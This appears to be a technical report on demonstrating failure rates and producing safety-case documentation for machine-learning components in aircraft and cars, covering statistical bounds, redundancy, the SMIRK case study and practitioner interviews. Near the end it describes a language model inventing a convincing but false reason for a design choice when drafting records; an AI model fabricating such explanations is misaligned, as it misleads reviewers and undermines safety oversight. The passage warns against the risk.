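1. A failure of the alert would have minor effects, because pilots also look out for the signs. The limit is one failure per 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree divides the permitted risk among the possible causes and allows missed signs a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000.
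3. The network processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches. The component confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, the same rule as in the earlier car example.
4. If the network misses each image with probability p, and errors in different images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is the sum of C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ for k from 7 to 12. Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12.
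5. This probability reaches 1 in 5,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai requires p to be at most 0.1, which leaves some margin.

A network that misses 10% of images could therefore be good enough, but the acceptable miss rate is sensitive to the model used to calculate it. An earlier analysis of the same system allowed the network to miss 19% of images and required five detections. Under Pai's formula, that combination would miss about one sign in 2,500, twice the limit.

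The assumption of independent errors matters even more. All 12 images show the same sign in the same light. If the network either detects a sign in every image or misses it in every image, a 10% miss rate means it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the requirements are still valid because random errors lie between perfect performance and consistent failure. This is unconvincing, because a network that detects or misses each sign in all 12 images can meet the 10% requirement and still fall far short of the safety target.

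Pai also requires developers to verify the original target on realistic image sequences, without assuming independence. That would expose the all-or-nothing network, but it requires thousands of separate approaches to signs. The analysis also leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs, so Pai describes the resulting requirements as too optimistic.

### EASA's limit on the generalisation gap

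For the error in development, EASA uses the error on the training data. Nobody can measure the error in operation directly, so a limit on the gap holds only with a stated probability. EASA gives this example from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can fit no matter how they are labelled.

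Suppose d is one million, n is ten million and δ is 5%. Then 2n/d is 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, so the top of the fraction is about three million. The fraction is about 0.3, and its square root is about 0.55. This limit is useless, because a network that made no mistakes on its training images could still be wrong about more than half of all new images. To reduce the limit to 0.01, the team would need about 124 billion examples, which a camera recording 30 frames a second would take about 131 years to collect.

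The limit is loose because it covers every model in the family, including one that memorises the training images. EASA accepts that the limit is often too high for large neural networks unless the team has an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests compressing the model to tighten the limit, or using a limit that comes from testing and does not depend on the model's complexity.

LM-14 adds little if the limit is loose. A network that is wrong about 2% of training images and 30% of test images has a gap of 0.28, which is below the limit of 0.55, but it makes too many errors to be used for finding runways. If the applicant calculates the limit from the test set, they would need a second, separate set to check it, because checking it against the same images proves nothing.

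### What MLEAP found about generalisation

The MLEAP Consortium considered 13 formulas in its work on generalisation, many of which use information about the particular network or its training. Some depend on how much replacing one training example changes the trained model. Others, called PAC-Bayesian bounds, depend on how far training moves the probable values of the weights from an initial guess.

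*MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues), a summary of the project's final report, reports that for moderately sized networks the formulas could give precise limits and some confidence that performance on the test set would persist. The results for deep neural networks were inconclusive, so applicants have no demonstrated theoretical way to meet LM-04 for the kind of network that most image systems use.

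Choosing a formula is also risky. The consortium cites research in which networks that scored better on some measures based on the size of their weights generalised worse. PAC-Bayesian measures did best overall. An applicant should therefore show that a formula predicts the generalisation gap for similar networks before relying on it.

The consortium dismisses a test-based limit by Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues because it depends on the number of candidate models, which could be infinite. This seems too pessimistic, because a team that finishes training 20 networks before it looks at the images used to compare them only has to count those 20.

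Even a tight limit on the failure rate would describe only average performance. Galibert and colleagues write that a figure of 95% accuracy leaves several issues open, including how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. They recommend adding error analysis, simulations and conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers designed to include the right one with a stated probability.

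### What separate test images can show

If the team chooses its network before it opens the test set, a formula called Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between the test error and the true error:

difference ≤ √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

With 10,000 independent test images and δ at 5%, the limit is about 0.014. It does not depend on the size of the network, so the team gets a far better result than the VC formula gave with ten million training images. If the team uses the same images to choose among 20 finished networks, the limit rises only to about 0.018.

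Pai uses this inequality to calculate how many samples the sign detector needs. The required miss rate is 0.1 and the highest tolerable rate is 0.124. Pai sets the permitted error to half the difference, 0.012, and δ to 1 in 1,000, which gives 26,393 independent samples. That number is feasible for a per-image requirement of this kind.

Very small error rates are much harder to show, because making the limit ten times tighter takes 100 times as many images. The MLEAP Consortium calculates that a difference of at most 0.0001, with 99% probability, would require 265 million test examples. (It also says that a difference of 0.01 with 90% probability requires almost 50,000, but its own formula gives about 15,000.)

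There is a more efficient method if the component passes every test. If its true failure rate is p, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent tests. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the team needs enough tests to bring this probability down to 5%. The answer is roughly 3 divided by p:

| Claimed limit on failures | Independent tests needed, with no failures |
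|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 5,000 (Pai's limit for missed signs) | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

A single failure makes the claim harder to support. A plan that allows for one failure needs about 47,400 tests to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the team retrains the network to correct the failure, it has a new network and must start the count again, preferably with new images.

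A component that only just meets its target failure rate will usually fail at least once during the tests meant to demonstrate it. To have a 90% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure, it needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000, more than 28 times better than the claimed rate. Developers should allow for this when planning the design and the test budget.

### Why 30,000 frames are not 30,000 tests

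These calculations require independent tests. Suppose a camera records 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, covering 200 encounters with pedestrians that each last five seconds. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 149 frames after the first in each encounter add little evidence. If the team counts each encounter as one test, 200 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%.

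Even separate encounters may have too much in common, for instance if all 200 took place on one sunny afternoon. The team should therefore report how many different days, places and cameras it used as well as the number of frames.

Repeating a test on the same image does not help support a claimed failure rate, because the uncertainty comes from which images the frozen network will receive. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong, so it depends on both the environment and the network.

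Suppose a detector misses 1 in 100,000 pedestrians in clear air and 1 in 1,000 in fog. In a region where 1% of encounters take place in fog, it misses about 1 in 50,000 overall. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a region where 20% of encounters take place in fog, the same detector misses about 1 in 4,800. A claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians would be true in the first region and false in the second.

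If the team recorded the weather in each test, it can recalculate the average failure rate for the new region. But it needs enough foggy encounters to estimate the failure rate in fog well, and the original test set may contain very few. A change that nobody recorded, such as a new style of reflective clothing, is harder to correct for. Pai recommends describing the ODD carefully and considering how long the mix of inputs is likely to stay stable, since the failure rate is constant only for that period.

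### Who breaks down the vehicle's target

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. The paper objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the AI component's permitted error rates as given. It argues that, for a Level 3 system, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not provide a way to derive those rates from the vehicle's risk target. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the target but is vague about how to do it.

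Less testing is needed to support a claimed failure rate when a driver is supervising. The BMW framework gives the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can correct it. About 3,000 hours of driving without a failure would support that rate. At Level 3, the driver cannot step in immediately, so the car's sensors and software have to be much more reliable.

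It is reasonable for a standard about AI components to leave the vehicle's target to other standards. But a developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 still needs a number from somewhere, and the BMW framework shows one way to get it. In its example, another vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane. The figures are illustrative:

- The car meets this situation once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times an hour.
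- If the car does not react, it always hits the vehicle.
- One collision in ten is fatal.
- Engineers allow this situation to cause at most one fatal accident per billion hours.

The permitted probability of failing to react is therefore 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2 million.

According to the framework, showing this would take about 2 million successful trials. That number appears to make the average estimate equal to the limit, which is a weak standard of proof. The same statistical method would still leave a 37% chance that the true rate was above the limit. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 6 million trials, or 300 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours.

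### Redundancy, monitoring and restricted use

The BMW framework relies mainly on redundancy to support a low failure rate. In a simplified example, a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the radar misses one and the lidar misses two. The framework estimates their failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many.

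Redundancy could also make the target for the blocked lane achievable. If three independent sensors each fail less than once in about 2,450 encounters, at least two will fail together less than once in 2 million encounters. The team could support that claim for each sensor with about 7,300 failure-free encounters, or 365,000 hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. That is still a lot of driving, but a test fleet could do it, and the team could stage some of the encounters on a track.

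As with the camera and radar in heavy rain, the weak point is the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, spray from a lorry blinds two of the three sensors at once. The pedestrian system then fails about ten times as often as calculated. Redundancy is attractive because it reduces the testing needed, but a test of 1,000 encounters has only about a 10% chance of including such a case, so it is too small to check the independence assumption. EASA asks applicants to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. The BMW framework analyses dependent failures separately and trains the sensors' networks on independent datasets, which should help with shared gaps in the data but not with the spray.

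Monitoring in service can check other assumptions. If customers' cars meet partly blocked lanes once every ten hours instead of once every 50, the permitted failure probability falls from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷. The manufacturer would then have to improve the system or limit its use, for instance by switching it off on certain stretches of road, which the BMW framework allows. Monitoring also provides far more data than any test fleet. But the evidence arrives after release, when a failure can already hurt someone, so it cannot replace the case for releasing the system.

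The third response is to require less of the component. EASA does this by initially excluding the most critical uses, and Pai's sign detector has a modest target because the pilot remains responsible for seeing the signs. The BMW framework describes a hypothetical automatic lane change whose permitted failure rate looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so its engineers advise leaving the function out.

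Restricting a system's use does not always make its target easier to meet. BMW's framework requires the system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers would in the same conditions. If the manufacturer limits the system to roads where people rarely crash, the system faces fewer hazards, but the human injury rate it must beat is also lower.

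## Where practitioners find the documentation hard to produce

To defend a claimed failure rate, a developer needs records of which drive each test image came from, which network the team tested and why the team chose it. Few people have published accounts of trying to produce a complete set of these records, and most of them were researchers building demonstrations, so their experience is only a rough guide to what a carmaker or an aircraft supplier would face.

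### SMIRK, a complete AMLAS safety case

The fullest account is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022). It covers SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and was published with the system's code, images and a safety case containing all 34 AMLAS items. The two-year project involved a Swedish research institute and several engineering companies. They worked independently of AMLAS's authors, but York's researchers gave them a workshop, which most companies will not have.

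SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an autoencoder, then reproduces the part of the image containing the supposed pedestrian. It reproduces unfamiliar objects poorly, so SMIRK ignores the detection if the copy differs too much from the original. This should stop the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones.

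The safety case was large even though the ODD covers only rural roads and the simulated scenes contain only what the team adds. Narrowing the ODD may save less paperwork than a developer hopes, because AMLAS requires the same 34 items however simple the roads are. The published lessons include no hours or costs, so a company cannot use them to estimate its workload.

The team tested SMIRK on 208,884 verification images:

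| Requirement | Network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss no more than 7% within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| No more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Miss a pedestrian in two or more of five consecutive images in at most 1% of sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues' last result fails the requirement as they wrote it, although they conclude that the component with the autoencoder meets every requirement. The written limit is 1%, but their results table uses 3%, so a reviewer would have to ask which one applies. The table's first row also mistakenly divides by all the images, including those without a pedestrian, which makes SMIRK look worse than it is. Among images with a pedestrian, the detection rates are 99.9% and 98.0%.

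A more serious problem is that most of the additional misses caused by the autoencoder involved men. It made SMIRK miss pedestrians in another 2,762 images, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of those images showed men. If men appear in half the images of adults at that distance, as they do in the whole verification set, SMIRK misses about 9% of them. This doesn't strictly break the 7% limit, which applies to pedestrians in general. But the team checked children separately as the most difficult group, and its summary of known errors does not mention men.

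These discrepancies endanger no one, because SMIRK will never drive a real car. The team also took more care than many companies might. Reviewers separately inspected the requirements and data specifications, compared their findings, and used the overlap to estimate how many problems remained. Even so, a file of this size is hard to keep consistent, and outsiders can find the discrepancies only because the team published everything.

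### Aviation case studies

Attempts to meet EASA's objectives have been more limited. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for seven of the 130 objectives and applies it to pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of instructions. The seven objectives cover users and their tasks, the concept of operations, the system's functions, the ODD, and the architecture of the component and the model.

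Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center developed the method because EASA does not specify which tools or processes applicants should use. The developer first writes a concept of operations that describes the current system, the reasons for changing it, the proposed system, how people and the system will share tasks, and typical operating situations. The developer then records the operating conditions in tables and derives the component's operational design domain (ODD) from them.

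The resulting ODD was more detailed than others for the same kind of system. The detail is useful but does not show that the ODD is adequate, and every extra parameter adds to the data the team must collect and document. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough for a complete assurance case. Two of them, Christensen and Stefani, also worked on the representativeness tests described earlier, so much of the practical evidence on EASA's data objectives comes from one small group.

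*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* covers more of the development process but relies on its own scoring scheme. Its example, Air Sight, uses a YOLOv8 network to identify military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. The IIIT Hyderabad researchers treated it as Level D software under DO-178C and gave it AI Level 2A. They combined automated checks with manual reviews of development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management (control of versions and changes).

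Besides the missing notes on light and weather, the researchers found that Air Sight had no structured process for updates after certification. Users had difficulty interpreting its decisions in complex, fast-changing scenes, and it encountered vehicles and conditions that the original data did not represent. These findings come from one experimental system that its own researchers assessed.

Their scoring scheme could also hide a missing document. It multiplies each activity's score by a weight and adds up the results, and a total of 90 or more out of 100 earns the top rating. If update management accounts for 2.5% of the total, a system with no update process could still score 97.5 and earn the top rating. An assessor would need to set a minimum for each essential activity as well as for the total.

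### Interviews and industry comments

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with ten people, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Eight of them worked at five companies, including a large carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications company. The other two were academics with industry experience. The interviewees' roles ranged from model developer to functional safety manager.

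The researchers sorted 194 statements into 17 difficulties. The numbers of people who raised the main ones were:

| Difficulty | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| No clear requirements for the variety or completeness of data | 6 of 10 |
| Safety standards give no suitable guidance on developing ML models | 5 of 10 |
| Hard to define measures for a runtime monitor | 5 of 10 |
| No guidelines or process for selecting data | 4 of 10 |
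| No access to the inside of the model | 4 of 10 |
| Unclear operating conditions | 3 of 10 |

These numbers are too small to estimate how common each problem is across the industry. The companies' contacts helped choose the interviewees, and almost half the quotations in the results come from one engineer who works on automated driving. The interviews took place before ISO/PAS 8800 and Issue 02 of EASA's guidance appeared, so the complaints about standards mostly concern ISO 26262. The interviews provide little information about labelling.

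Companies' comments on EASA's proposals might fill some of these gaps, but few are public. EASA expects its draft rules on AI trustworthiness to benefit innovation and efficiency. Outsiders cannot easily compare that expectation with companies' comments because, as of September 2026, the agency had not published its responses to them. For the proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, EASA asked for comments by email. The published total of comments on the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 does not show how many concerned workload.

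The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) published a joint position, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). Their priorities include strong data governance and transparent, explainable systems. Meeting those demands would probably require more records, but pilots would not have to produce them.

### No accepted method

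Some documents are hard to write because nobody has agreed on what would make them adequate. One of Heyn's interviewees asked, of the training data, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another was required to collect images in varying weather and did not know what that meant in practice. Counting images in each cell of an ODD grid gives a partial answer, but someone still has to choose the cells and the minimum number of images for each.

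A pedestrian detector has to learn what is not a pedestrian. SMIRK's team found that it had to include images of cylinders before the network could tell people from simple shapes. Cameras on a real road would record bins, signposts and animals without anyone planning it. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to write requirements for such negative examples when the data come from a simulator.

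The MLEAP project's results on generalisation in deep networks were inconclusive, so an applicant may be unable to produce evidence of generalisation however much time it has. *Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that ISO 21448 offers no specific methods for ensuring safe generalisation. The report gives the views of the partners in AITHENA, an EU-funded project on AI in automated vehicles, and is not a survey.

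Interviewees had similar questions about runtime monitors. They did not know which confidence score to use or how confidence related to correct behaviour. One also complained that checking each detection a second time lowered the share of real objects that the system found. SMIRK's results support this complaint. Within 80 metres, the autoencoder cut false positives from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. A developer therefore has to document the missed detections a monitor causes as well as the false positives it removes.

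ISO/PAS 8800 addresses some of the interviewees' complaints because it covers data in detail, which ISO 26262 did not. Developers must still decide how much data is enough.

### Information that another company holds

One of Heyn's interviewees said a model was opaque because the supplier did not want to reveal all the details, whereas people often attribute opacity to the nature of neural networks. His team could see the model's inputs and outputs, but could not tell whether an error arose in recognising an object, planning a response or carrying it out. Companies that buy pretrained models have a similar problem.

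Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding restrictive protection of intellectual property. Suppliers have commercial reasons to refuse, so a contract listing the records they must provide might be more realistic. The supplier could show the most sensitive records only to an independent assessor. Buyers should agree on these terms before choosing a model, because they have less bargaining power once the rest of the car depends on it.

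Fear of liability can also lead people to leave information out. SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest legal responsibility. To keep the project going, the team removed most of the links between individual partners and their work, and accepted that this weakened its research. In a real safety case, an assessor might need to know who reviewed a document and whether that person was independent of its author.

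### Records that nobody kept

Four interviewees described a lack of guidelines for selecting data. This may be partly because teams choose data by "grown habits" that nobody has written down. Developers train a network on some images, look at its mistakes and collect more images. After dozens of rounds, they may remember that one dataset worked better but not why they built it.

Wijbenga and colleagues also say that documentation is often insufficient for full transparency, though they do not report how many projects they examined. Air Sight's missing notes on light and weather are an example. A team can sometimes recover such details by looking at the images again, but it may not be able to work out why someone discarded other images.

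Starting assurance work late does not always cause trouble. SMIRK's team built a prototype before applying ISO 21448 and AMLAS, and found that it could still use what it had learned. It then recorded changes to the specifications as individual, traceable updates. A simulator makes a late start easier because the team can generate a scene again if its records are incomplete, whereas a team that drove through real fog without measuring the visibility cannot recreate the scene to measure it.

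Storing the records can be difficult too. SMIRK's labelled images take up 185 gigabytes, while GitHub, where the team published its code, recommends keeping each project below five gigabytes. None of the partners volunteered to store the data for the long term, and AI Sweden, a non-profit organisation, agreed to do so only after lengthy negotiations. A manufacturer has more money than a research project, but it may need to keep every version of its data for as long as the cars or aircraft remain in use.

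### Retraining reopens the file

SMIRK's team attributes the autoencoder's poor performance at close range to a shortage of close-up training images. Suppose it added more and retrained the autoencoder without changing any requirement. By AMLAS's own list, it would have to update about 14 of the 34 items:

- the development data, the data generation log, the data validation results and the data argument
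- the model, its development log, the internal test results and the model-learning argument
- the verification results, the verification log and the verification argument
- the erroneous behaviour log, the integration test results and the deployment argument

A retrained model might also need new verification images. A company that retrains every month would have to repeat all this work each time, so the effort required for each update matters more than the effort required for the first safety case.

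Practitioners have published especially little about such updates. Air Sight's developers had no structured process for them, and SMIRK's report covers only the first version. Wijbenga and colleagues point to a gap in the United Nations rules on vehicle software updates. Manufacturers must identify the systems that an update could affect, but need not analyse how it might change an AI system's behaviour.

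### Different meanings for the same term

SMIRK's team spent substantial time agreeing on what its test results meant, and the term "false positive" caused particular confusion. If the network draws a box around only part of a child 75 metres away, the box may overlap the correct one too little to count as a correct detection. An ML engineer then records a false positive, even though a child is there and the car should brake. Most of the false positives that remained within SMIRK's ODD were of this kind.

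The team solved the problem by using "false positive" only for the network and "ghost braking" for a car that brakes when it should not. It also recommends training everyone on a project in these measures. This advice is easy to follow, but the first row of SMIRK's results table shows that it is not enough by itself.

Terms also differ between industries. In the car industry, the ODD normally describes the conditions for the whole system. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA calls this the operational domain and uses "ODD" for the more detailed conditions of the ML component. A supplier that sells the same camera network to a carmaker and an aircraft manufacturer could therefore send one of them an ODD that describes the wrong set of conditions.

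A shared glossary would help with these terms, but not with harder questions like what counted as unsafe treatment in York's sepsis work.

### Several frameworks for one product

A company that makes an automated car may have to consider ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. Wijbenga and colleagues add to this list ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving systems, and Automotive SPICE, a framework for assessing how well a company develops software. The EU's AI Act also affects vehicle approval, and the United Nations has separate regulations on cybersecurity, software updates and automated lane keeping. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, while European authorities approve them before sale.

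This list shows how many documents a company must read, but not how much work it must duplicate. SMIRK offers some practical evidence on that point. Its team used ISO 21448, then still a draft, for the whole braking system and AMLAS for the ML component, and found that they fitted together well. A company could reuse many records across the three frameworks if it noted where their demands differ:

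| Record | AMLAS | EASA | ISO/PAS 8800 | Difference to allow for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where data came from and what happened to them | Data generation log | DA-04, DM-07 | Clause 11 | AMLAS concentrates on reasons, EASA on reproducing each operation |
| How the team chose and trained the model | Model development log | LM-02, LM-05, LM-07 | Clause 10 | EASA expects requirements for the choice in advance |
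| Robustness tests | Verification results | LM-12, LM-13 | Clause 12 | EASA separates stability from robustness |
| Tests after deployment on the target computer | Integration test results | IMP-08 to IMP-10 | Clause 12 | EASA repeats specific tests on the converted model |

The safest approach is to keep one record that meets the strictest version of each requirement. The company would still need to write a separate argument or compliance table for each framework, but it would not have to run the same test three times. SMIRK's team did not measure whether combining the two methods saved time.

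### Lighter demands for lower risks

EASA's main answer to concerns about workload is proportionality, which it told Halldale would let low-risk applications advance more rapidly.

This should help with records that are difficult but possible to produce, and less where the necessary method or information does not exist. Air Sight was already at Level D, the lowest level with any DO-178C objectives, but its developers still could not check its performance in weather that nobody had recorded. A lower level can make that gap more acceptable, but users still need to know whether the system works in rain.

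### Automatic record-keeping

Software can remove much of the routine work. Wijbenga and colleagues recommend tools such as ClearML, which keeps track of versions of a dataset, and FiftyOne, which helps engineers explore the images. With tools of this kind, each training run could automatically store:

1. the exact version of the images and labels
2. the code, settings and random starting values
3. the resulting weights
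4. the scores on each dataset, with the date

If some labels turn out to be wrong, the team can then find every network trained on them. It can also reproduce a training run for an assessor, and a late change to a test limit would leave a record.

Automatic records do not explain decisions. A log might show that the team trained 20 networks and kept the fourteenth, but not that the team rejected the ninth because it failed to detect people in wheelchairs. Someone has to write down the reason, preferably on the same day. The logging tool also becomes part of the evidence, so the team needs grounds for trusting it.

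AITHENA adds standard forms called data cards and model cards. Its model card has sections for general information, the model's design and data, intended use, performance, ethics, and risks. Wijbenga and colleagues want regulators to require a card for every AI system in connected and automated vehicles. A card would summarize the system well for someone new to it, but none of these sections is specifically for tracing a result back to a safety requirement. A developer would have to add those links before the card could contribute much to a safety case.

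### AI-assisted drafting

AI can turn stored records into readable documents and compare documents. An AI reviewer given SMIRK's safety case could have flagged that the limit was 1% in the requirement and 3% in the results. Finding such discrepancies may be one of AI's most useful applications here, because a person can check each one in a few minutes.

Using a language model to write missing explanations is much riskier. If a development log gives no reason for choosing a network, the model can produce a convincing reason, such as better performance in rain, even if the team never considered rain. The invented reason would be worse than a gap because a reviewer would not know that anything was missing. A drafting tool should link every factual statement to a stored record and leave a visible blank where there is none.

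In *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion*, Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank (2025) describe a related, early-stage project to build a database of aviation rules and standards that AI tools can use to find requirements or spot gaps in an application. Their first attempts to identify headings automatically failed because the documents' formats varied too much. They expect human checking of the whole database to take "extremely high effort" and are testing random checks instead. Random checks can estimate the number of incorrect entries but leave most of them uncorrected.

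Tan ran a small practical test, though in structural engineering and not machine learning. Tan divided the analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units of work and decided in advance how AI could contribute to each. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that a finer simulation grid would give the same answer, so the process required an engineer to decide instead of allowing an automatic pass.

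The same division of work would suit an ML safety case. A program can check whether a draft quotes the right test score, but an engineer has to judge whether the test images were good enough. Tan designed and ran the only trial of the approach, and does not claim that it saved time.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Tan cites research that found both experts and beginners rely too much on automated advice, and that training alone does not prevent this. Using a second AI model as the reviewer may not help enough either, because another study Tan cites found that more than 350 language models tended to make the same mistakes. A tool may not need formal qualification by EASA if its output is fully and independently checked, but for a safety case as long as SMIRK's, that check could take up much of the time the tool saved.
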